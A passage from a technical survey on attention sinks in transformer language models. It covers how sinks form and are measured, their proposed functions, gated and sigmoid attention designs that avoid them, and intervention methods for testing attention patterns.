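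## How attention sinks form and how they are measured

Attention sinks distort several of the measures described so far by lowering row entropy, raising algebraic connectivity and pulling attention rollout towards the first token. Correcting for them requires knowing which tokens are sinks and how strongly each head attends to them. A simple measure exists for sinks on the first token, but sinks also form on other tokens, and different models produce them in different ways.

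### From null attention to attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied how attention in GPT-2 small relates to grammar. On average, 57 percent of the attention went to the first token of each sentence, and in some heads over 97 percent did. Other tokens seemed to attend to it by default when nothing else was relevant. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. To compute row entropy, they rescaled the remaining weights and left out tokens with more than 90 percent of their attention on the first token, because rescaling would give those rows too much influence.

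In the same year, *What Does BERT Look At?* reported that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. This token occurs twice in a text of up to 128 tokens, so equal attention would give the two copies about 1/64 in total. The separator gave more than 90 percent of its own attention to itself and the other separator, which suggests that it wasn't collecting information about the passage for other tokens to read, since it should then have attended broadly. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while non-nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to the separator also had little effect on BERT's predictions. The researchers therefore suggested that attending to the separator works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

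*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, credits Xiao and colleagues (2023) with first identifying the pattern in large language models. Xiao and colleagues named it "attention sink" and attributed it to the softmax constraint, which forces a token to place its attention somewhere, and to the first tokens being visible to all later ones.

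### The sink rate

Gu and colleagues turned this observation into a number. For each head, they average the weight that all $T$ tokens of a text give to token one:

$$α_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

The sink rate is the share of a model's heads for which $α_1$ exceeds a threshold $ε$. They set $ε$ to 0.3 and $T$ to 64 tokens. They acknowledged that no principle determines the best threshold, and chose one that was fairly strict and did not depend too much on length.

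$α_1$ still depends heavily on sequence length. In the eight-token example from the first section, it is 1 for the perfect sink, 0.63 for the content-selecting head, 0.34 for uniform attention and 0.25 for the previous-token head. Uniform attention would therefore count as a sink at a threshold of 0.3, because the first few tokens have so few others to attend to. Its $α_1$ drops below 0.3 at ten tokens and is 0.07 at 64.

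Long texts cause the opposite error. Suppose token one always scores 5 higher than every other token. Then $α_1$ is 0.83 for 64 tokens but 0.20 for 2,000, so the same head counts as a sink head in the short text but not in the long one. Gu and colleagues found that sink rates in real models also fall as texts get longer, and fall faster at higher thresholds. Sink rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same threshold and text length.

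The sink rate also ignores how far heads are above the threshold, so a head with an $α_1$ of 0.31 counts as much as one with 0.99. A high $α_1$ does not mean that a head is idle. For example, the content-selecting head is well above the threshold and still retrieves "Sally" and "Mary" when it finds a match.

Su and colleagues define a sink differently, as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average over all tokens by a large factor, for example 1,000. But every row of an attention map sums to 1, so the average total is always 1, and no token can receive more than the number of rows. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could not contain a sink, even if every token attended only to the first one.

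### Natural, random and repeated text

To test whether sinks depend on meaning, Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on ordinary text, random tokens and a single token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

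Random tokens lowered the rate only moderately, so most sinks do not need meaningful text. The subject of natural text made almost no difference. Neither did the additional training that turns a base model into a chat model, except in Mistral-7B, where the rate fell to 88.3 percent.

The zeros in the last column result from how these models handle position. Mistral and LLaMA use the rotary scheme, which changes queries and keys but adds nothing to the token vectors, so all copies of a repeated token enter the first layer with the same vector. Attention then averages identical value vectors, which gives the same result whatever the weights are. The feed-forward network also turns identical inputs into identical outputs, so the copies remain identical in every later layer. The first token no longer stands out, and the attention disperses. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token,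 so its first token remains distinct and most of its sinks survive.

A repeated token is an extreme case of broad attention without integration. Removing the sink spreads the head's attention weights over many tokens, but any other set of weights would give the same output.

### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues also trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters not counting the word vectors, on 5 billion tokens of text. Sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became stronger over the remaining 18,000 steps. The final sink rate was 18.2 percent, far below that of the large models in the table. Size alone does not explain the gap, because sinks also occur in Pythia-14M, a published model with 14 million parameters.

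A lower learning rate delayed and weakened the sinks, while batch size had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, had a stronger influence. Without it, the sink rate was 15.2 percent. The rate rose to 41.1 percent at five times the usual penalty and fell to 6.1 percent at twenty times, where the model also predicted text much less well. Sinks disappeared when the researchers trained the model for the same number of steps on much less text. The usual signs of overfitting did not explain this.

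Training data also affects where a sink forms. When the researchers replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.0 percent. When they replaced the first two, most of the sinks moved to the second token, where the rate was 14.1 percent, compared with 2.0 percent on the first. Putting the same token in the second or third position of every text moved the sink to that token.

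By contrast, sinks formed with every position scheme tested, and even with none. They did not form when each token could attend only to a small window of recent tokens.

### Massive activations and small value vectors

A token becomes a sink when its key matches the queries of most other tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues traced this match to the first token's hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. From an early layer on, this vector has a much larger norm than those of other tokens because a few of its entries are extremely large. Sun and colleagues (2024) had named these entries massive activations.

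The next attention layer first normalises the vector, dividing all its entries by their typical size. In a vector with one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1, normalisation divides everything by about 15.7, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.06. An ordinary vector whose entries are all of size 1 would stay the same. Little remains of what distinguished the first token from other words, so its key now depends mostly on which entries are large.

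The resulting key is shorter than average, which by itself would lower its scores. But a dot product depends on direction as well as length:

$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_1\rVert\,\cos(q_i, k_1)$$

The first key is short, but its angle to most queries is small enough that its attention score is still high. In effect, the key adds nearly the same amount to the first position's score whichever token is attending.

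The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so heavy attention to it adds little to a head's output. To test whether the value vector's length affects where sinks form, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra position with a learned key and a fixed value vector. When that value vector was zero, 73.3 percent of heads used the extra position as a sink and none used the first token. When it had length 20, with a single non-zero entry, only 1.5 percent used the extra position and 25.9 percent used the first token. The models predicted text about equally well in both cases. This suggests that training tends to place sinks where they can absorb attention without affecting the output.

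### How a model recognises the first token

A layer can give the first token an extreme hidden state only if something already distinguishes that token from the others. In models with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while each later token's output is an average of several value vectors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that this difference starts the formation of the sink. Averages of different vectors lie closer to the overall mean than the individual vectors do, which leaves the first token as an outlier.

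Tracing the outlier through the first layer of Llama-2-7B revealed a feed-forward neuron with unusually large weights. The neuron responded strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its output went mainly into a few entries of the first token's vector, which produced the massive activations. That vector became much longer at the same point in the network where attention to the first token jumped.

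They then created sinks elsewhere. When they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, it became a new sink. They got the same result by leaving the mask alone and moving that token's attention output $o$ away from the mean output $μ$:

$$o' = μ + λ\,(o - μ)$$

Larger values of $λ$ produced stronger sinks. Multiplying the whole output by $λ$ did not produce one, so length alone was not enough.

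Li and colleagues describe the cause as high variance, which they measured across texts that began with random tokens. But many models begin every text with the same start marker, whose vector has no variance across texts. In ordinary use, the first token's value vector still remains unmixed, even without this variance.

This account fits the result for repeated tokens, since averaging identical vectors changes nothing and every copy looks unmixed. It also explains why Gu and colleagues usually found no sink on the earliest token in a sliding window, since that token has already received information from tokens before the window. The account is harder to reconcile with their models trained on sequences that open with two random tokens, where sinks formed on the second token even though it can attend to the first.

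GPT-2 marks its first token in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, examined the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned constant vector $b$ to every query. This splits the score into two parts:

$$(W_Q x_i + b)\cdot k_j = W_Q x_i \cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j$$

The second part depends only on the token receiving attention, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every attending token. It is especially large for the first token. The first feed-forward network turns that token's position vector into a signal with three massive activations, and the key matrices turn this signal into a key that points in roughly the same direction as $b$.

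Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 excerpts of ordinary text, mathematics and computer code, each 40 tokens long. The table shows the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of an excerpt to token one, over layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Weight on token one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the constant $b$ from all queries | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
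| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Give token one the position vector of token two | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens one and two | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Erase the word vector of token one | 0.561 |
| Disable the key weights for the three massive activations | 0.367 |
| Disable three randomly chosen sets of key weights | 0.563 |

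The position signal is clearly essential, and it doesn't matter what the first word is. The paper calls the other parts necessary too, but removing $b$ still leaves 45 percent of the sink, so "contributing" would be more accurate. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that something else must also contribute.

They conclude that no single mechanism explains all sinks. Many models with strong sinks have no constant in their queries, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without position encodings. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks, which is also evidence against the neuron in Llama-2 being a general requirement.

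The two accounts are compatible if each applies to a different type of model. Llama-2 has no position vectors, so the causal mask is the most obvious source of information about which token comes first. In GPT-2, giving the first token the second token's position vector almost eliminates the sink, even though the first token still attends only to itself. So an unmixed value vector is not enough to create a strong sink in GPT-2.

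### Changes before a sink forms

Attention sinks can form before massive activations appear, even though massive activations seem to be the common step in these accounts. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, recorded the layer at which at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, counting only attention from the seventeenth token onwards. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. Under a strict criterion, extreme activations rose abruptly at layer 6 in both groups. This rise came too late to cause the sinks at layer 3 and cannot explain why the two groups differed.

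Yang and Song instead used singular values to measure how much a text's token vectors vary along each of their main directions. To rule out depth as an explanation, they compared prompts only at the same layer of the same model. Adding the singular values to data on current attention raised the score for predicting which prompts would form a sink in the next layer from 0.857 to 0.913, where 1 is perfect. In the strictest comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink formed. It was less reliable on 372 new Qwen3 prompts, where the improvement two layers before the sink was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

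They also changed the singular values directly after a layer computed its attention, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. On their measure of sink strength, later sinks became slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 (−0.008) and GLM-Z1 (−0.015) but slightly stronger in GPT-OSS (+0.056). The experiment supports a causal link between the spread of token vectors and later sinks, but the opposite signs make it hard to describe a general mechanism.

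### Sinks on other tokens

The sink rate for token one does not count sinks on later tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sink on the eleventh token in LLaMA2-7B-Chat that behaved just like the one on the first. The paper calls such sinks primary because they appear in early layers and last through the rest of the network. Secondary sinks appear mainly in the middle layers, attract less attention and last for 2 to 22 layers.

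In DeepSeek-14B, for instance, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of a long chain of reasoning looked ordinary up to layer 22, although by layer 19 they could already be distinguished from other uninformative tokens. The feed-forward network in layer 22 then turned their vectors towards that of the first token. The longer the vector it produced, the stronger the sink was and the longer it lasted. Secondary sinks emerged where attention to the first token was weakest, so they may compensate for its decline, although Wong and colleagues show only that the two coincide.

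They tested 11 model families and list secondary sinks in six, all of them Qwen models or close relatives. The list omits the DeepSeek models used as the main example. In models with secondary sinks, deleting only the first token before computing entropy or connectivity does not remove every sink, and the tokens to delete vary from layer to layer.

Sinks can also move while a model generates text. Diffusion language models produce text by revising all its tokens over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which write one token at a time. In Llama and Qwen, the sinks stayed on a few early tokens. In the diffusion models, they moved from earlier to later positions, and their location varied by orders of magnitude more between steps. The diffusion models have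 no causal mask, so no token is always limited to attending to itself. This fits Li and colleagues' account, but the comparison did not test it.

Vision transformers also lack a causal mask. Su and colleagues report that sinks in these models tend to fall on background patches with little information. Darcet and colleagues (2023) gave such models extra input tokens, called registers, to use instead of these patches.

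In translation models, the main sink can be at the end of the text. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages. They measured cross-attention, in which the translation being written attends to the source sentence. The marker at the end of the source sentence accounted for nearly all of the 78 to 87 percent of attention that went to special tokens. Tags that identify the language received only 1.5 to 2 percent, and ordinary words 9 to 17 percent. (A later passage in the paper puts the tags' share at 40 to 45 percent, which contradicts these figures.)

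Mutisya and Mugane then removed the tags, punctuation and special tokens, rescaled the remaining weights and compared the average attention over each source sentence with a uniform distribution. The similarity rose from 36.7 to 70.7 percent. The sink had hidden how widely the remaining attention was spread. However, the higher figure doesn't mean that attention was uniform at each step, because averaging over all the steps of a translation can make sharp attention look uniform.

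## What attention sinks do, and models built without them

Researchers have proposed several explanations for attention sinks. A sink may let a head switch off, slow the spread of information between tokens, or be a side effect of how the middle layers represent text. Researchers can test some of these ideas using newer designs that give heads another way to switch off.

### Switching a head off

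A head can output almost zero by attending to a token with a very short value vector, and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B seems to work this way. In an example text, Barbero and colleagues found that the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore adds a large vector to the residual connection when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise, much like an if-else statement.

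Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active for a token when it contributes a lot to that token's vector and dormant when it contributes little. They studied the difference with an artificial text of single characters, in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, however, the next character repeats the one before the "t", "e" or space, so "he" is followed by another "h".

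Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on this text. At the three trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character, which is the one to copy. At all other characters, it attended to the start marker, which had the shortest value vector. The feed-forward network handled these ordinary characters, so the head's output was not needed there. They argue that the sink and the short value vector reinforce each other during training, because heavy attention to the marker favours a shorter value vector, and a shorter vector reduces the effect of that attention on the head's output.

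A head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B shows the same two states on real text. It is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to the first token.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for such differences across 20,000 passages of web text by comparing those with the strongest and weakest sinks in Pythia-410M. The two groups differed in sink strength mainly in the middle and last layers, and their row entropy in the early layers was almost the same.

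### Slowing the spread of information

Dormant heads may also help the model as a whole. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much, which in the extreme leads to rank collapse. Their sensitivity bound sums the products of attention weights along all routes between two tokens. No route from a later token can pass through token one, so any weight on the sink there leaves less for these routes.

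Suppose a sink takes 80 percent of every token's attention in every head. Each link between two other tokens then has a fifth of the weight it would have if those tokens shared all the attention in the same proportions. Compared with the same route without the sink, a route with one such link contributes at most 1/5 as much, a route with two at most 1/25, and a route with three at most 1/125.

Since the bound gives only a maximum, the researchers also tested the idea directly. They replaced "greatest" with "best" in a text and recorded how much the token vectors changed throughout Gemma 7B. The vectors changed much more without the start marker. In the four heads they display, removing the marker also made the attention maps much smoother. In another test, they asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The final token vectors lay closer to their average without the marker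 than with it, and this difference grew with the length of the list.

A smoother attention map has higher row entropy, and its thresholded graph would probably have more links, so both measures would suggest more integration. But the model had become more sensitive to swapping one near-synonym for another, and its tokens had become harder to tell apart. More integration by these measures therefore doesn't mean that the model works better.

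Removing the marker may also give the model an input unlike those in its training. Barbero and colleagues trained a model of about 120 million parameters on texts that always began with the marker. Removing it reduced the share of sink heads from 90.8 to 0.05 percent and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900). A similar model trained without a fixed marker had sinks in about 65 percent of its heads whether or not the text began with the marker, and its loss hardly changed. A model can evidently come to depend on one particular token as its sink, but it is harder to say how much of the damage comes from excess mixing and how much from the unfamiliar input.

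The bound also suggests that sinks should become stronger in longer contexts and larger models. To test the effect of length, the researchers trained small models with different context lengths on the same amount of text. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although all the models reached similar losses.

To test the effect of model size, they compared three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts, measuring the share of heads that gave the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.8. That share was 46.0 percent in the 8B model, 73.5 percent in the 70B model and 78.3 percent in the 405B model. This increase fits the prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation. If the heads of larger models are more specialised, each will be relevant to fewer tokens and dormant more often.

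Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to the 405B model goes to the first token. The section they cite for this figure instead reports that 78.3 percent of heads give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention. The first token's share of total attention could therefore be anywhere from about 63 to 96 percent.

### A task that requires a sink

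Experiments like these show that trained models use sinks, but not whether models need them. Ran-Milo proved that a single softmax head does need a sink for a task in which it must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position.

The proof assumes that each token vector has three entries that mark it as the start marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other entries are random, except in the start marker, where they are zero. The model has no residual connection or feed-forward network, and its error is the largest it makes at any position of any possible text. As this error approaches zero, the attention weight on the start marker must approach 1 at all non-trigger positions, in all but a vanishing fraction of texts.

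The argument works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at a non-trigger position, the head gives a substantial weight to an ordinary token.
2. The output there must be close to zero, so the value and output matrices must shrink that token's vector to almost nothing.
3. Because the content is random, this must happen to many different tokens, including two that differ clearly in some entry.
4. Place each of these two tokens in turn before the same trigger. The correct averages differ, but the head's outputs are nearly the same, so at least one of them must be wrong.

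The start marker avoids this conflict because the average doesn't depend on it. The same argument applies to any attention rule in which the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight.

ReLU attention doesn't have this restriction. It sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, s_{ij})}{i-1} \quad \text{for } i > 1$$

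With ReLU attention, a head can give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the task exactly, with equal positive scores at the trigger and zero everywhere else. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained ReLU models solved the task about as well as softmax models and formed no sinks. Guo and colleagues also found that ReLU attention removed the sinks in their copying task.

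The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position. It still assumes one head per layer. The assumption matters because two heads can solve the task without a sink at any non-trigger position. At those positions, both heads average all the tokens except the start marker, and the second reverses the sign of its output, so the two outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to the start marker instead, which leaves the first head's average intact.

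Ran-Milo's softmax models with several heads still formed sinks, although one head in a four-layer model gave the start marker almost no weight. The sum-to-one rule is clearly part of the reason sinks form, but in models with many heads, a full explanation also has to cover why training favours sinks over other solutions.

### Sinks and compressed middle layers

In the middle layers of many language models, the token vectors seem to lose much of their variety, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the first token's massive activations cause both compression valleys and attention sinks.

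They measure variety with the singular values $σ_j$ of the table of token vectors $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{σ_j^2}{\sum_k σ_k^2}$$

Unlike row entropy, this measure does not use attention weights. It is low when most of the squared length of the vectors lies along a few directions. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

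$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

A single very long vector is therefore enough to produce a low value. For example, 1,000 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have an entropy of 10 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times as long, the entropy falls to 0.02 bits, although the other 999 vectors have not changed. A compression valley by this measure doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the text. Repeating the calculation without the first token would show whether the other vectors also become more alike.

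In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, the first token's vector usually grew longer at about the same depth that entropy fell and sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in its length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later.

The researchers then removed what the first feed-forward network in LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token. The token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate was zero in every layer, compared with the usual 85 to 100 percent. This is good evidence that massive activations cause the sinks in this model. In some other models, though, sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

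Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive a three-phase theory from these results. In roughly the first 20 percent of the layers, broad attention mixes information. From there to about 85 percent of the depth, sinks limit mixing and the representations are compressed. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grow to match the sink token's in length, and many heads attend to the current or previous token. The boundaries vary, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer.

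As evidence that the phases have different functions, the paper compares how useful each layer is for different tasks. Simple classifiers trained on the token vectors worked best at 25 to 75 percent of the depth. The researchers also applied the model's output layer directly to its intermediate layers to get answers to multiple-choice questions. In the larger models, the accuracy of these answers stayed flat until about halfway through the layers and then rose sharply. Another possible explanation for this second result is that a middle layer may contain the answer in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

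The main evidence that early layers integrate information is their high row entropy, but indiscriminate averaging would also produce high entropy. The middle phase is also hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, where the middle layers seemed more active than the rest. Part of the disagreement could come from the two papers' different thresholds for a sink, 0.3 and 0.8. A head with an average weight of 0.5 on the first token counts as a sink in only one of them.

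### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to switch off, giving them another way should make sinks unnecessary. The survey by Su and colleagues groups the main alternatives into gates, modified softmax functions and learned attention biases.

Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function that turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others:

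$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

All the weights in a row can then be close to zero. Gu and colleagues found that this change prevented sinks in models with up to 1 billion parameters, as long as they did not rescale the weights to sum to 1.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate after it. The gate multiplies each entry of the head's averaged value vector by a number between 0 and 1, before the output matrix:

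$$o_i = W_O \Big( g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j \Big), \qquad g_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate depends on the attending token, so a head's gate can be open for one token and almost closed for the next.

The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. The table shows seven versions of a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

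| Version | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Output gate for each entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One output gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Output gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
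| Output gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0 |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

The last row supports the idea that sinks let heads switch off. When a gate can at most halve a head's output, the head still needs a sink, and the first token receives almost as much attention as without any gate. The gate on the value vectors also leaves much of the sink in place. This gate depends on the token receiving attention, so it cannot switch a head off for one attending token and on for another.

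These results make it unlikely that every model needs a strong first-token sink as a fixed reference point, contrary to what Ruscio and colleagues' account might suggest, unless something else in the gated models has taken over that role. They do not settle whether sinks exist mainly to switch off single heads or to limit mixing in the whole model, because a nearly closed gate does both.

These results are also evidence that massive activations are not the only cause of sinks. The gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activations by 88 percent, but attention to the first token fell by only 36 percent. Ran-Milo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studying GPT-2 and caution that a remedy designed for one architecture may not work in another.

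Removing the sink can explain only part of the gated models' better performance. The version whose gate could not go below 0.5 kept its sink and still achieved nearly half of the best version's improvement in perplexity. The version with the shared gate achieved 85 percent of that improvement, although 30 percent of its attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, which allows computations that two successive matrices cannot perform. Adding more attention heads helped less, with a perplexity of 5.953.

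In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the improvement was modest, from 6.180 to 6.130. But gating made training more stable. In one setting, the ordinary model diverged at a high learning rate while the gated model trained successfully.

The largest difference appeared in long contexts. At 32,000 tokens, the longest context in training, the ordinary version of the small model scored 79.5 and the gated version 79.8. The researchers then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position scheme without further training. At the new limit, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. The researchers suggest that the adjustment disrupts the sink on which the ordinary model relies, but they did not test this explanation separately.

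OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a simpler method, a learned sink score. Each head has an additional score $z$ that takes part in softmax but belongs to no token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

If all the real scores are far below $z$, most of the attention goes to the extra score, which has no value vector and so contributes nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still observed first-token sinks in GPT-OSS, particularly in the middle layers, even though one would expect the extra score to make them unnecessary. The sinks' strength rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because layers that can attend to the whole text alternate with layers limited to nearby tokens.

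The researchers suggest that the first token remains useful because it has a value vector, which lets a head add a constant vector to its output. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' results in small models, where adding a position with a value vector of zero was enough to move the sink away from the first token. That extra position had a learned key, so its score could vary with the attending token, whereas the score in GPT-OSS is the same for every attending token. This difference may matter, but neither paper compares the two designs in otherwise identical models.

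### Are maps without sinks easier to read?

There is little direct evidence that attention maps are more informative without sinks. Qiu and colleagues show that adding a gate largely removes the sink from the maps. In layer 21 of one model, for example, the first token's share of attention fell from 83 to 4 percent. In the last layer, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens. But they did not test whether the new maps better indicate what a head does or which tokens affect the answer.

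Gating also makes dormant heads harder to identify from attention maps. In an ordinary model, a strong sink with a short value vector suggests that a head is dormant, but in a gated model a dormant head can have any attention pattern, because the gate suppresses its output afterwards. Two heads could have identical flat rows but gate values of 0.9 and 0.02, so that the first contributes 45 times as much as the second. The average gate value of 0.116 in the best version suggests that strong suppression is common. Interpreting these maps therefore requires the gate values as well, and when each output entry has its own gate, no single number describes how strongly a head is suppressed.

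Sigmoid and ReLU attention keep this information in the map because the weights in a row don't have to sum to 1. In Ran-Milo's exact solution, all weights are zero except in the trigger's row, where every token in the average has equal weight. The map therefore shows when the head acts and what it averages, although the task is artificial and has a known answer.

Computing row entropy for such a head first requires rescaling each row to sum to 1, which discards the row's total weight. A row of eight weights of 0.9 and a row of eight weights of 0.001 both become uniform, with an entropy of 3 bits. Rescaling causes a similar problem in GPT-OSS, where the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1 and the missing share is the attention that went to the learned sink score.

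## Testing attention patterns by replacing or removing them

Entropy and graph measures describe an attention pattern but can't show whether the model relies on it. Researchers test this by changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes. The result depends on what replaces the original weights, and the output can sometimes stay the same because the model computes it another way.

### What each test isolates

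In the eight-token example, the content-selecting head divides the attention of the last "Aunt" between "Sally" and "Mary". The table shows what five common interventions do to that token's row of the attention map. The map from another text comes from the version in which "Uncle" replaces the second "Aunt", and the average map is the mean of that map and the original.

| Intervention | Weights of the last "Aunt" | What it tests |
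|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 on "Sally", 1/2 on "Mary" | – |
| Remove the head | None | Whether the model needs the head's output |
| Uniform weights | 1/8 on each token | Whether it matters which tokens the head selects |
| Average map | 3/4 on "Sally", 1/4 on "Mary" | Whether the weights have to depend on the input |
| Map from another text | 1 on "Sally" | Whether the model needs the weights for this particular text |
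| Block the link to "Mary" | 1 on "Sally" | Whether the model needs what this link carries |

Different tests can give different results for the same head. A previous-token head has the same attention pattern for every text, so replacing that pattern with its average across texts changes nothing, but replacing it with uniform weights would stop the head from singling out the previous token.

Researchers remove a head by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the head's average output. Zeroing also deletes any constant vector the head adds that later layers depend on, so it can worsen the model's performance even if the head carries no information about the text.

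Replacing a head's attention weights with uniform ones can give misleading results when the head has a sink. Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to a sink with a value vector of zero and spreads the rest evenly over seven other tokens. Uniform weights raise the total share of those seven tokens from 0.01 to 0.875, so the head's output vector becomes about 88 times as long. If the model then fails, the reason may be that the head's output should have stayed small. Keeping the sink's share fixed and making only the other weights uniform avoids this problem.

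Researchers block a link by setting its score to minus infinity before softmax, which also multiplies the row's other weights by $1/(1-A_{ij})$ so that they sum to 1. Blocking "Mary" doubles the weight on "Sally", and blocking a sink with a weight of 0.8 multiplies the other weights by five. Fesser and colleagues therefore pair this test with a second one, which keeps the attention map and replaces only the sink's value vector. The first test shows whether the model depends on attending to the sink, and the second shows whether it depends on what the sink contains.

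### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's prediction. Their main models used a recurrent network, not a transformer, to read the text in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the resulting vectors for the final prediction.

They shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the model gave a lot of weight to "waste". Moving that weight to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. They found many cases in every dataset where very different weights gave nearly the same prediction. The clearest exception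 was recognising diabetes from medical records, where a few words were probably enough to indicate the diagnosis.

Attention also agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, with an average rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when the network processed each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from different words, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word there. The same concern applies to the upper layers of a transformer.

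Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure detaches the attention weights from the parameters that produce them. The procedure also searches for weights separately for each text. Many sets of weights can give the same output, because an average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

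The first experiment tested whether the tasks needed learned attention by training the same network with its attention weights frozen at uniform. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

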